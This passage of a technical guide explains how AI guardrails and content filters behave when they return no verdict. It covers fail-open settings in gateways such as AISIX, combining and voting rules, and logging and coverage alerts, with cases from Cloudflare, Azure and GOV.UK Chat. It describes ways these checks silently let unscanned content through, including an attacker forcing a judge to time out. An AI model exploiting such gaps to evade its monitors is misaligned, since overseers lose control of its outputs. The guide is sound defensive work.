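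The libraries also treat real violations differently. OpenAI's *Tripwires* says that OpenAI's library halts the run by default when a check finds a violation. Mend's *Enforcement* says that Mend's library returns the finding and continues unless the developer sets `suppress_enforcement=False`. If a developer using Mend turned on strict error handling and changed nothing else, the program would stop if the jailbreak detector crashed but continue if the detector found a jailbreak.

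None of the settings in the table limits how long a control may fail open or records who owns the choice. A team has to keep those parts of its declaration outside the product and translate the rest into the product's settings. Where one switch covers several controls, the team can sometimes create a separate client for each group of controls that should fail the same way. In OpenAI's library, for example, the hospital could put its gates in a strict client and its reading-level check in one that continues after an error.

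### How one AISIX switch misleads

*Guardrail Behavior* shows that an operator has to know a lot more than the value of AISIX's `fail_open` to predict what a guardrail will do when it can't finish a check.

Before version 0.11.0, a guardrail that didn't set `fail_open` let requests through unscanned when the service behind it was unreachable. Since that version, it blocks them. The change affects configuration files that omit the field and guardrails that operators create after upgrading. Customers of the enterprise edition kept their old behaviour because that edition had always stored an explicit value. The developers also removed the `mandatory` field, which could make a guardrail block after a failure even when `fail_open` was true.

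Another change had the opposite effect. AISIX's keyword and personal-data guardrails run inside the gateway and never call a service, and older gateways ignored `fail_open` on them. Newer gateways apply the setting when they can't read the content, such as a request body that fails to parse. If an operator set `fail_open` to true on a keyword guardrail back when it did nothing, the guardrail will stop refusing unreadable requests as soon as the gateway is upgraded. The developers advise reviewing guardrails with this setting before the upgrade.

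An upgrade can make one guardrail stricter and another more permissive, even if the configuration stays the same. An operator who had heard only that AISIX now fails closed by default would expect stricter guardrails and could miss one that had become more permissive.

What the switch covers also depends on the kind of guardrail. On keyword and personal-data guardrails, it governs both requests and responses. On every other kind, it governs only requests, and a second setting, `output_fail_open`, governs responses. If an operator sets only `fail_open: true` on a guardrail that calls an outside service, users will still get no answers when that service is down.

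The gateway can refuse a request even when every guardrail is in monitor mode, although an operator would reasonably expect it to block nothing. If an outside service is down, the request still goes through. But if the gateway can't read a request, it refuses it before any guardrail has produced a verdict that monitor mode could soften. Setting `fail_open` to true prevents this refusal.

The table gives the result for several cases, assuming that only one guardrail applies and every other setting is at its default.

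| Guardrail and mode | `fail_open` | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside service, block | true | Service down when a request arrives | Request proceeds |
| Outside service, block | true | Service down when the answer is ready | Answer blocked |
| Keyword, block | true | Gateway can't read the request | Request proceeds |
| Keyword, block | true | Streamed answer leaves nothing that the gateway can scan | Answer refused |
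| Outside service, monitor | false | Service down when a request arrives | Request proceeds |
| Outside service, monitor | false | Gateway can't read the request | Request refused |

The developers deliberately made the refused stream an exception. If the guardrail can't scan any of the text that the gateway is holding for it, the gateway refuses the answer regardless of the `fail_open` setting, because it would otherwise release unscanned text. The setting also has no effect when the gateway can't put a masked version of the text back into the answer.

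A streamed answer can also exceed its buffer, which is 262,144 bytes by default. A separate setting, `on_buffer_exceeded`, controls what happens then, and by default it blocks the answer. If an operator changes it to `fail_open`, the gateway releases the held text unchecked and doesn't record a bypass.

Each of these rules has a reason, and the developers document them in unusual detail. But the effect of "fail_open: false" depends on the kind of guardrail, the direction of the traffic, the mode and the version of the gateway, so copying the setting into a failure declaration isn't enough. The declaration should describe what happens to the work in each event, alongside the setting and the software version. Whoever upgrades the gateway can then check whether the setting still produces the declared result.

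### What standards and law ask for

NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy requirements for US federal information systems, comes closest to requiring a failure declaration. Its entry SC-24, "Fail in Known State", has blanks where an organisation fills in the types of failure, the components affected, the state the system should end up in and the information it should preserve. For the hospital's order gate, the failure would be a missing verdict, the state would be an order drafted but not submitted, and the information would be the order and the cause of the failure.

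SI-17, "Fail-Safe Procedures", requires organisations to list failure conditions and a procedure for each. NIST's examples of what staff might do after a failure range from doing nothing to shutting down processes. Both SC-24 and SI-17 let an organisation choose its failure behaviour but require it to state that choice. NIST includes SC-24 only in its baseline for high-impact systems and SI-17 in none of its baselines.

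Article 15 of the EU AI Act is less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something abnormal happens. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. A provider could therefore comply without a written entry for each control, though such entries would be useful evidence of how the system handles faults.

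MITRE's CWE-636 classifies failing open as a security weakness. It would apply to the hospital's order gate if the gate failed open, but not to its reading-level check, because a discharge summary that is hard to read doesn't make the hospital's system less secure.

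## Combining several controls when one has no verdict

A failure declaration covers one control, but a piece of work often has to pass several. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's assistant to prepare a patient's discharge. The assistant drafts the discharge summary and proposes an order for the medicines the patient will take home. The summary lists those medicines, so the program releases both documents or neither. All three controls must run on this package, and the program has to combine their results into one decision.

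### Allow, deny and missing

If every control has to allow the work, three rules cover every case:

- If any control denies, the combined result is "deny".
- If every control allows, the combined result is "allow".
- In all other cases, the combined result is "missing".

For two controls, A and B, this gives:

| | B allows | B denies | B is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A allows** | allow | deny | missing |
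| **A denies** | deny | deny | deny |
| **A is missing** | missing | deny | missing |

If any control denies, the combined result is "deny", because no verdict from a missing control could change it. The result is "missing" when no control denies but at least one has no verdict, since that control might have denied. Three controls have 27 possible combinations, of which 19 give "deny", seven give "missing" and one gives "allow".

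The rules are easy to program, but it matters which list the program goes through:

```
def combine(due, results):
    verdicts = [results.get(control, "missing") for control in due]
    if "deny" in verdicts:
        return "deny"
    if verdicts and all(v == "allow" for v in verdicts):
        return "allow"
    return "missing"
```

This version goes through the controls that are due and counts any without a result as missing. A version that went through only the results received would not detect a missing control. If the reading-level check never ran, that version would return "allow" based on the other two allows. If no control ran, it might still return "allow", because Python's `all` is true for an empty list.

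### Applying the declarations before or after combining

The program can apply each control's own declaration and then combine the resulting actions, or it can combine the raw results first and apply one policy whenever the combined result is "missing".

Suppose the order gate and the reading-level check allow the package, but the groundedness check times out twice. The raw results combine to "missing", and the groundedness check's declaration puts the package in a queue until the judge recovers. If instead the order gate has no verdict and the other two controls allow the package, the raw results still combine to "missing", but the order gate's declaration sends the order to a pharmacist.

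| Missing control (the others allow) | Declarations applied first | One policy: block | One policy: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness check | Package waits in the queue | Blocked | Released |
| Order gate | Pharmacist reads the order | Blocked | Released |
| Reading-level check | Released | Blocked | Released |

A single policy treats all three cases alike, because the combined result doesn't identify the missing control. Releasing would submit unchecked medication orders, while blocking would be safe but wasteful. If each control has 99.5% coverage and they fail independently, about 15 of every 1,000 packages lack at least one verdict. Blocking would stop all 15, while following each control's declaration would release the five or so that lack only a reading-level verdict.

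When two controls return no verdict and their declared failure actions differ, the stricter action should apply. For example, if the order gate and the reading-level check both time out, a pharmacist still has to read the order.

The program should combine the raw results before it starts any fallback. If the reading-level check denies the package while the order gate has no verdict, the package stops anyway, so the pharmacist doesn't need to read the order yet.

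### Keeping the raw result

The program should store what each control returned next to the action that followed. In the groundedness example, the record would be:

| Control | Raw result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Order gate | allow | release |
| Groundedness check | missing (timeout) | hold |
| Reading-level check | allow | release |
| Combined | missing | hold |

If the program converted each missing verdict to "allow" or "deny" and kept only the result, a timeout in the reading-level check would look like an approval, and a timeout at the order gate would look like a denial. Gemini CLI's policy enforcer loses information in the same way.

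The hospital also needs the raw results when it reconsiders a declaration. Its groundedness check failed open while clinicians still reviewed every summary. Before making the check fail closed, the medical director would want to know how many of last month's summaries the new rule would have held. The hospital couldn't count them if the program had stored each missing verdict as an "allow".

### How XACML handles a decision it cannot reach

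Access control engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013) is a standard language for rules about who may use which resource. Hal Lockhart, who had written in 2001 about policies failing open and closed, co-chaired its committee. In XACML, a "policy decision point" evaluates the rules, and a "policy enforcement point" grants or refuses access.

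The decision point returns one of four decisions. "Permit" and "Deny" are verdicts. "Indeterminate" means the decision point could not evaluate the request, for example because a network error prevented it from retrieving a policy. "NotApplicable" means it has no policy for the request. A separate status code gives the cause of a failure.

OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point. A deny-biased one grants access only on "Permit", so it fails closed. A permit-biased one refuses access only on "Deny", so it fails open. The base kind has no defined behaviour for "Indeterminate", so whoever builds it chooses. Both biased kinds apply one policy to the combined result, although they may first consult another decision point or resubmit the request.

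Before that, a combining algorithm has to merge the results of the rules and policies. The table shows what three of these algorithms would do with the hospital's controls if each control were a policy that could return either verdict.

| Algorithm | Order gate missing, others permit | One denies, one missing, one permits | All three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Deny | Indeterminate |
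| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |

Deny-overrides gives the same results as the three rules for allow, deny and missing. With permit-overrides, one "Permit" overrides every other result, which suits cases where approval from any one of several people is enough.

Deny-unless-permit returns "Permit" if any one control does, so it is a less strict way of failing closed than its name suggests. If the hospital used it to combine the three controls, the reading-level check could authorise a medication order that the order gate had never judged. OASIS recommends the algorithm for the top level of a set of policies, where it guarantees a definite answer. The hospital could safely combine its controls with deny-overrides and then apply deny-unless-permit to the single result. The second step would turn "Indeterminate" into "Deny",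 so the program would still have to store the raw result.

Deny-overrides ignores "NotApplicable" when another policy permits the request, so a control that returned it because of a misconfiguration would be left out of the decision without anyone noticing. OASIS recommends adding a policy that denies any request no other policy matches.

### What the finer kinds of Indeterminate add

XACML 2.0 had a single indeterminate value, according to *XACML 3.0 in Answer Set Programming* (2012). Version 3.0 has three, which show what the failed policy could have decided:

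- Indeterminate{D}: it could have denied but not permitted.
- Indeterminate{P}: it could have permitted but not denied.
- Indeterminate{DP}: it could have done either.

Suppose the hospital adds a list of forbidden drug combinations, which can only deny an order, and a list of routine orders, which can only permit one. The order gate permits an order, but one of the lists fails to load. Deny-overrides still returns "Permit" if the missing list is the one of routine orders, because that list cannot deny an order. If the list of forbidden combinations is missing, it returns "Indeterminate", because that list might have denied the order.

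A failed control therefore delays work only if its verdict could have changed the combined result. A team can get the same benefit without XACML by recording in its inventory which verdicts each control can return. But XACML uses the finer kinds of "Indeterminate" only while combining results. The decision point's final response contains a plain "Indeterminate", so an enforcement point can't use the finer kinds to choose a fallback.

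OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps the three kinds and these combining algorithms.

### Voting when one voter is missing

Some teams put the same question to several judging models and follow the majority. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains the notation for such votes in industrial shutdown systems. "2oo3", or two-out-of-three, means that at least two of the three devices must vote for a shutdown to trigger it.

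Suppose the hospital gives its order gate three judges. The program can require either two allows to submit an order or two denials to withhold it. Both rules give the same result when all three judges vote. If one judge times out and the other two disagree, the first rule withholds the order and the second submits it.

The same thing happens in hardware. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes three controllers wired to vote on whether equipment keeps running. If one fails so that it always votes for shutdown, either of the others can shut the equipment down alone. If it fails so that it always votes to keep running, both of the others must vote for shutdown to stop the equipment.

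A program can also drop the missing vote and take a majority of the votes it received. With two votes left, the outcome of a tie depends on whether the code tests for "more than half" or "at least half". With one vote left, a single judge decides, and the log shows unanimous agreement. If the hospital's rule was that no order goes out unless two judges approve it, an outage that leaves one judge lowers the requirement to one approval without anyone having decided to change it.

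To see how much the standard moves, suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of orders, good or bad, and the judges err independently.

| Situation | Bad orders allowed | Good orders denied | Orders without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges vote | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0% |
| One missing, counted as a denial | 1% | 19% | 0% |
| One missing, counted as an "allow" | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| One missing, a split vote counts as missing | 1% | 1% | 18% |
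| Two missing, the remaining judge decides | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Counting the missing vote as an "allow" lets through almost seven times as many bad orders as the full vote. Judging models tend to make the same mistakes, so real differences would probably be smaller, but in the same direction.

For a gate, it is usually best to keep requiring two matching votes and to treat a split as a missing verdict. The program can then retry the third judge or send the order to a pharmacist. To do this, it has to keep every vote until the end. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) points out that a majority rule, unlike the usual algorithms, can't be built by combining results two at a time. Once a program merges an "allow" and a "deny" into one result, it loses the count.

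Nuclear engineers treat the loss of a voting channel as a change that needs approval. According to reactor protection training from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, two-out-of-three logic still works when one signal fails, whether that signal falsely calls for a shutdown or fails to call for one, while testing a one-out-of-two system leaves it with a single sensor. B&WOG, a group of reactor owners, described a system that shuts a reactor down when two of four channels call for it. Operators may bypass a failed channel, which leaves two-out-of-three. The regulator limited this bypass to 48 hours, after which operators must set the failed channel to call for a shutdown, so that any one of the other three can complete it. The owners argued for an unlimited bypass, which several plants already had. The negotiation was over what the vote should be with a channel missing, and a team with three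 judges can record the same decision in its failure declaration.

### One model call or several: GOV.UK Chat

A team can also ask one model several questions in a single call. This saves money, but if the call fails, every answer is missing. The UK's Government Digital Service faced this choice with GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot that it began opening to more people this year (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

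Its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), dates from July 2024. Testers who tried to provoke bad answers had found problems that the developers did not think better instructions would solve, so the team decided to check each answer after the main model had written it. It considered three designs:

- One call per guardrail would be transparent and flexible, and each guardrail could use a different model. It would also cost more, take longer and use up more of the provider's rate limit.
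- One call for all guardrails would be cheaper and faster, but less transparent, and the complex instructions might cause failures.
- A model fine-tuned for the task could be accurate, but would need a large set of training examples and later retraining.

The team chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it faced a deadline for a live pilot and the single call had been accurate in its tests while using fewer resources. The record contains no plan for a call that returns nothing. Because the pilot was closed, the team accepted that some unsuitable answers might get past the guardrails, but that reason weakens as more people gain access.

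Suppose a service has six guardrails and 100,000 answers a day, and 0.5% of calls fail independently.

| | One call for all six | One call each |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Missing guardrail verdicts | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Answers missing at least one verdict | 500 | about 2,963 |
| Answers missing all six | 500 | almost none |

Both designs lose the same number of verdicts but spread the losses differently across answers. If the guardrails fail closed, the single call is better because it stops 500 answers instead of nearly 3,000. If they fail open, separate calls are better because an affected answer usually still gets the other five checks. Separate calls lose this advantage in an outage that affects all six, and they make throttling more likely because they send six times the traffic.

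The single call was still in use in April 2026, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. The page directs developers to Anthropic's testing tool, so the team has probably changed models. A separate checker looks for jailbreak attempts in the user's question. When checking the answer, the model returns `False | None` if it finds no problem, or a reply such as `True | "3, 4"` if guardrails 3 and 4 were triggered. Because this format lists only violations, the reply would be the same whether the answer passed guardrail 5 or the model overlooked that guardrail. Asking for a verdict on every guardrail would expose an incomplete reply, but would make replies slightly longer.

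A team can also choose a design between the two, making one call for each group of questions that should fail the same way, much like using separate clients for OpenAI's library.

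## Recording missing verdicts separately from real ones

In GOV.UK Chat's replies, an overlooked guardrail looks the same as one that the answer passed, and many logs have the same ambiguity. If the hospital's log stores only whether each summary went out, approved and unchecked summaries look identical, and nobody can count the unchecked ones later.

### The fields of a record

The program should write one record for each control that is due on each piece of work. Besides an identifier for the work, the control's name, the route and the time, the record needs five fields:

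| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `completed` | True if the control reached a verdict on all the content, otherwise false |
| `verdict` | "allow" or "deny"; empty if there is none |
| `cause` | Empty if the check completed; otherwise absent, timeout, error, unusable or partial |
| `action` | What the program did with the work: release, withhold, hold or review |
| `declaration` | The version of the failure declaration in force |

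Four of the hospital's records might contain:

| Case | Control | `completed` | `verdict` | `cause` | `action` | `declaration` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Groundedness check | true | allow | | release | 7 |
| Violation | Order gate | true | deny | | withhold | 7 |
| Bypass | Reading-level check | false | | timeout | release | 7 |
| Fail-closed refusal | Order gate | false | | error | withhold | 7 |

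The pass and the bypass have the same action, as do the violation and the refusal. Only the other fields tell them apart.

The `completed` field is needed for partial verdicts. An empty verdict already shows that something went wrong, but a partial verdict is not empty. If the reading-level check judges only the first few pages of a long summary, the record contains "allow" as the verdict, "partial" as the cause and false under `completed`. The program can also use the field to reject contradictory records, such as one marked complete but with no verdict.

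The causes come from a fixed list because free text is hard for a program to count and can leak data. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, older versions of the AISIX gateway could store a reason written by an operator's own script, which might include text from the request or a secret. Newer versions store a short tag such as "custom_timeout", but upgrading doesn't clean the old records.

Readers of the log can use the declaration's version number to tell whether a change in behaviour came from a new policy or a fault. If the hospital switches the groundedness check from failing open to failing closed, the actions in its log will change suddenly, and so will the version number.

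Sometimes a verdict arrives after the work has gone out, for example when the program retries a check the next day. The program should then add a second record and leave the first one unchanged, because even if the late verdict is "allow", the work still went out unchecked.

Records from monitor mode need two more fields, one for the mode and one for the cause. The mode matters because a "deny" in monitor mode still leads to a release. The cause matters because if an AISIX guardrail in monitor mode can't reach its service, the gateway records "would_block", the same label it uses for a real match, and adds a failure tag. If a team counted every "would_block" to predict how much traffic a new rule would stop, its total would include outages.

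### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Storing a missing score as a number can do more than skew a statistic. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has a product that uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score. Website owners use the scores in their own rules for blocking automated visitors. The model needs a file of "features", the traits of a request it uses to make its prediction. A database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its servers so that the model can keep up with new bots.

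Cloudflare (2025) describes how this arrangement failed. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions. Because the query didn't specify a database, it then also returned entries from a second one. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file had more than 200, which exceeded the bot-detection module's limit of 200.

The company was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one. The two versions responded to the oversized file differently:

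- The new proxy crashed, because its code assumed that loading the file would succeed. Visitors to the affected websites saw an error page.
- The old proxy reported no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Website owners who had rules against bots then blocked large numbers of real people. Owners who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

The cause was hard to find because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually. At first some files were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which is hosted on other companies' servers, went down by coincidence. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers didn't stop the bad files until 14:24. They then restored an earlier file. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06.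 Cloudflare calls it the company's worst outage since 2019. Its planned repairs include a review of how each part of the proxy handles errors.

At 13:05, while the cause was still unclear, the engineers had moved two internal services to an older version of the proxy. Errors fell, although that version had the same fault. A graph of error rates would therefore have shown an improvement while the bot scores were still wrong.

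The old proxy turned a missing verdict into a wrong one by scoring it zero, which customers' rules could act on like any other score. Those rules evidently treated a low score as a sign of a bot. If a high score had meant a bot, the same zero would have let every bot in. Whoever sets a default of zero therefore chooses between failing open and failing closed, probably without realising it.

A default score outside the normal range is no safer. Suppose the hospital's groundedness check returned a score from 0 to 1 and the program withheld any summary that scored below 0.7. A default of −1 is below 0.7, so the program would withhold the summary as if the check had found an unsupported statement. Many programming languages have a special value for "not a number", but greater-than and less-than comparisons with it are always false. With that value as the default, a program that withholds summaries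 scoring below 0.7 would release the summary, and one that releases summaries scoring at least 0.7 would withhold it.

The score field should be empty when there is no score, and the program should check `completed` before it uses the score. An empty value alone isn't enough protection because, although Python raises an error if a program compares an empty value with a number, JavaScript converts the empty value to zero first.

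Zeros also distort averages. Suppose the average groundedness score is 0.90 and a one-hour outage leaves 4,167 of the day's 100,000 summaries without a score. If the program stores zeros, the average falls to about 0.86, and the team may look for a decline in the assistant's writing. If it leaves the scores empty, a database will normally skip them, so the average stays at 0.90 and the outage shows up in the coverage figure.

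Records of failures should also be small, because they arrive in large numbers during an outage. At Cloudflare, debugging systems automatically added information to every uncaught error, which used enough computing power to slow the responses that still worked.

### Azure's unfiltered answers

Some providers do report that a check didn't run, but in a place where a program can easily miss it. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models with a content filter that screens prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response looks almost the same as one for an answer that passed:

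| Event | HTTP status | `finish_reason` | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer passed | 200 | "stop" or "length" | No error from the filter |
| Filter blocked the answer | 200 | "content_filter" | Usually no text |
| Filter blocked the prompt | 400 | None | Error code "content_filter" |
| Filter didn't run on the answer | 200 | "stop" or "length" | Error code "content_filter_error" |

When the content filter returns no verdict, the response still has status 200, the web's code for success, and "stop", which means that the model finished normally. The only sign of trouble is an object that contains the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. The code for a violation is "content_filter", so a log search for that string will also find missing verdicts.

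The location of the error has also varied. An October 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering* put it in a field named `content_filter_result`, while the current documentation puts it in `content_filter_results`, with an "s". In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, posted on Microsoft's forum in January 2025, henry_coding101 (2025) included an Azure OpenAI response that contained both fields. The error was in the singular one, and the plural one was empty. A program that followed only the current documentation would have found no error and treated that answer as having been through the filter.

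The user had added a Cantonese term for self-harm to a list of forbidden words. The filter blocked prompts containing the term but let through an answer containing it, and the user concluded that the list couldn't block answers. One reply suggested adding more variants of the term. That might help if the filter had run and missed the word, but it had reported that it didn't run, and nobody in the thread established why.

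A program that uses this service should look for the error in both fields. It can also count an answer as checked only when the answer's annotations cover every expected category, so that a renamed error field can't turn a missing verdict into a pass. Azure can return these annotations, which list each category with a severity and whether the filter blocked it. The posted response had a full set for the prompt and none for the answer.

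Azure's filter fails open, but the customer's program can still fail closed. When an answer arrives in one piece, the program receives it before the user does, so it can record the missing verdict and then withhold the answer if the failure declaration requires it.

### Coverage and the range of possible flag rates

Once the records separate missing verdicts from real ones, the team can calculate how much of the work the control checked and how often it found a violation. Let N be the number of pieces of work due for a check, V the number that got a verdict, and D the number of denials.

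Coverage = V / N

Flag rate among checked work = D / V

Suppose the hospital produces 100,000 summaries, the groundedness check reaches a verdict on 99,500 of them, and 199 of those verdicts are denials. Coverage is 99.5%, and the flag rate among checked summaries is 199 / 99,500, or 0.2%.

The hospital may also want the flag rate for all 100,000 summaries, meaning the share that the check would have denied if it had reached a verdict on every one. It can't know this exactly, because the other 500 might contain no violations or nothing else. But the rate must lie between two limits:

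Lowest = D / N = 199 / 100,000 = 0.199%

Highest = (D + N − V) / N = 699 / 100,000 = 0.699%

A badly designed log makes one of these limits look like the true rate. If the check fails open and the program stores each bypass as a pass, the reported rate is 0.199%. If it fails closed and the program stores each refusal as a violation, the rate is 0.699%.

The hospital switched this check from failing open to failing closed when clinicians stopped reviewing the summaries. With such a log, the reported violation rate would have jumped to three and a half times its old value on the day of the switch, even if the summaries and the judge hadn't changed. During an hour-long outage with no verdicts, the log would show no violations if the check failed open and only violations if it failed closed.

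The gap between the two limits equals the share of work without a verdict, here 0.5 percentage points, which is 2.5 times the flag rate of 0.2%. To narrow the gap to a tenth of the flag rate, the hospital would need 99.98% coverage, or 20 missing verdicts in 100,000.

Checking some of the missing cases is usually easier. After an outage, the program can submit the summaries to the judge again. If the judge still can't handle them, people can read a random sample. Suppose they read 100 of the 500 and would flag two. The best estimate is ten violations among the 500, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about one to 35. Adding these to the 199 known violations gives a flag rate between about 0.200% and 0.234%. An afternoon or so of reading would remove most of the uncertainty, if the readers apply roughly the same standard as the judge.

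These limits allow only for missing verdicts. To find the wrong ones, the hospital needs a separate test of accuracy.

### Counting work that the control never saw

The formulas depend on N, which a control's own log can't supply reliably. An absent control leaves no record, so skipped work would be missing from both V and N.

Suppose a software update disconnects the groundedness check from the overnight batch, which produces 20,000 of the 100,000 summaries. The check still runs on the other 80,000 and returns a verdict on 79,600 of them.

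| Source of N | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The check's own log | 79,600 / 80,000 | 99.5% |
| The count of summaries produced | 79,600 / 100,000 | 79.6% |

The first figure is the same as on a normal day. The count has to come from a part of the product that works even when the control fails, such as the code that creates each summary or the system that receives it. The hospital should also calculate coverage for each route. In this example, the overnight batch would show zero coverage, which is easier to interpret than a fall in the overall figure.

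The two counts must use the same unit. According to API7's *Metrics Reference*, the AISIX gateway counts each client request once but may run a guardrail several times on one streamed answer. If a team divided guardrail runs by requests, three runs on one answer could hide two answers that no guardrail checked. Matching records to summaries by identifier avoids this. Each summary should have one record from each control that should have run on it, and a nightly job can list any summaries that are missing a record.

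A missing record doesn't always mean the control was absent, because the logging system can lose records too. AISIX queues its usage records and counts those the queue rejects, for example because it is full. API7 warns that the gateway can also lose records after the queue accepts them, and that the counter doesn't include those losses. The hospital can reduce the ambiguity by writing a short record before it calls the judge and completing it afterwards. An unfinished record then shows that the check began but the program crashed or lost the result, and the nightly job should count it as a missing verdict.

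### Alerts on coverage

An alert on the number of violations will not detect a control that has stopped working. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails* makes this argument about Acteon, a gateway that can ask a language model to approve actions such as sending a message. If an attacker makes the model time out and the control fails open, the share of denied actions stays level or falls. Penserai therefore recommends alerting on errors first. Its sample alert triggers when errors average more than 0.1 per second over five minutes.

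A fixed number like this suits only some levels of traffic. The hospital's order gate handles 10,000 orders a day, or about 0.116 per second. If the hospital copied the sample, the alert would not fire until about 86% of the checks were failing, and it would not fire at all if the gate were absent. An alert on coverage adjusts to the amount of traffic and covers both cases, as long as N comes from outside the control.

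A five-minute window can cause too many false alarms for a control that runs on few requests. The assistant receives about 347 requests in five minutes, and at normal coverage a control due on all of them would miss about two. An alert for coverage below 95% would trigger at 18 missing verdicts, which would hardly ever happen by chance. But only about 35 of those requests are medication orders, so two missing verdicts are enough to push the order gate below 95%. If failures were independent, the order gate would have about four false alarms a day by chance.

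A one-hour window solves this for the order gate. It contains about 417 orders, so the alert triggers at 21 missing verdicts, compared with the usual two. In a complete outage, the gate would still reach 21 in about three minutes.

A second alert should detect slow declines in coverage. If daily coverage of the summaries falls from 99.5% to 99%, the share of missing verdicts has doubled, although no single hour may look unusual. The team can then look for the causes. More timeouts might mean that the summaries have become longer, and more unusable replies might follow an update to the judging model.

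Quiet periods can prevent an alert from firing or trigger it falsely. With no traffic, coverage is zero divided by zero, and a monitoring tool may display "No Data" and trigger nothing. Penserai avoids this in its alert on the share of denials by adding a tiny number to the denominator, which makes the result zero. Doing the same for coverage would trigger the alert in every quiet period, because zero coverage is what it detects. The coverage alert should apply only when some work was due, and a separate alert should fire when the count of work due stops arriving.

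According to API7, most of AISIX's counters don't exist until the first event of their kind, so a dashboard that shows no bypasses may mean either that the guardrail has never failed open or that it has never run.

Alerts matter most for controls that fail open, because users are unlikely to report those failures.

### How existing products count missing verdicts

AISIX records the reason for each bypass in the usage record's `guardrail_bypassed_reason` field, and a counter tracks the number of bypasses for each reason. For example, "lakera_timeout" means that the screening service Lakera replied too slowly. Guardrails that fail closed use the same list of reasons when they refuse a request, so an outage has the same name whether the guardrail blocks the request or lets it through.

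An empty reason field doesn't prove that a guardrail read the content. The field is filled only when a guardrail fails and lets the work through, so it is also empty when no guardrail was attached or the route runs none. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, it can also be empty when a guardrail ran but read only part of the content. On passthrough routes, which forward requests in a provider's own format, the gateway scans whatever text it can decode and records no bypass for the rest. A record needs an explicit entry, such as `completed: true`, to show that a check took place.

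If several guardrails fail open on one request, the field holds only the first reason. A record can also show both a bypass and a block. For example, the check on a prompt may fail open, so the prompt goes to the provider, and a second guardrail then blocks the answer. Counting that request only as blocked would hide that an unchecked prompt had left the organisation.

AISIX also times each guardrail run and labels it with a result and an error type. A refusal after a failure has the result "blocked", the same as a real violation. In the version that *Guardrail Behavior* describes, the error type distinguishes the two, because it gives the cause of a failure and is "none" for a violation. API7 describes a version in which the error type was "none" for both, so an operator's main clue to an outage was that the blocked runs all took about as long as the timeout. In that version, the gateway's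 simple count of blocks has no error type label and mixes violations with refusals after failures.

The table compares the newer AISIX behaviour with two other systems.

| System | Real denial | Failed closed | Failed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISIX | "blocked", error type "none" | "blocked", with the cause | "bypassed", with the cause |
| Acteon | Counter of denials | Counter of errors | The same counter of errors |
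| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Rejection with "no_error" | Rejection with an error type | Separate counter, no cause |

Acteon's error counter shows how often the judge was unavailable but not what happened to the work. To find out, an operator also needs the `fail_open` setting that applied at the time, which is one reason to store the declaration's version and the action taken in each record.

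When a webhook call fails, Kubernetes counts the requests it rejects separately from those it allows. For rejections, Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_rejection_count metric* lists error types that distinguish a failed webhook call from an internal Kubernetes error. The fail-open counter has only the webhook's name and type, according to Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric*, so it doesn't record why the webhook gave no answer. For webhooks that decide users' permissions, *package metrics* in the Kubernetes code documentation lists more detailed fail-open categories, with separate values for timeouts and invalid responses. These counts exclude requests that the caller cancelled.

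The rejection counter is also older. pkg.go.dev, a site that documents software libraries, lists it as new in version 0.16.4 of the Kubernetes library and the fail-open counter as new in version 0.24.0. Between those versions, operators had a dedicated count of failures that stopped work, which users would have noticed anyway, but no dedicated count of failures that let work through.

Envoy by default returns a 403 both when a check denies a request and when the check itself fails, so users can't tell the two apart from the status code in the access logs.

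NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding controls to a language model, counts each request when it arrives and separately counts requests that are blocked and requests that end in an error. The *Metric Reference* warns that a request refused because a queue is full appears in two counters, so adding them together would count it twice. The request count is a good basis for N within the library, but it leaves out work that never reaches the library.

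The library's metrics for model calls follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for metrics and logs. A call gets an error type only if it raises an error, so a team can use these metrics to detect an unavailable judge but needs its own records to find refusals and other unusable replies. If a provider doesn't report how many tokens a streamed answer used, the library records nothing rather than zero, a distinction NVIDIA notes is deliberate.

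### When a model explains the failure

Some controls use a language-model agent that looks things up before it decides. The hospital's groundedness check might retrieve a patient's allergies through a tool. If the tool fails without raising an error, the agent receives an empty reply and may misinterpret it.

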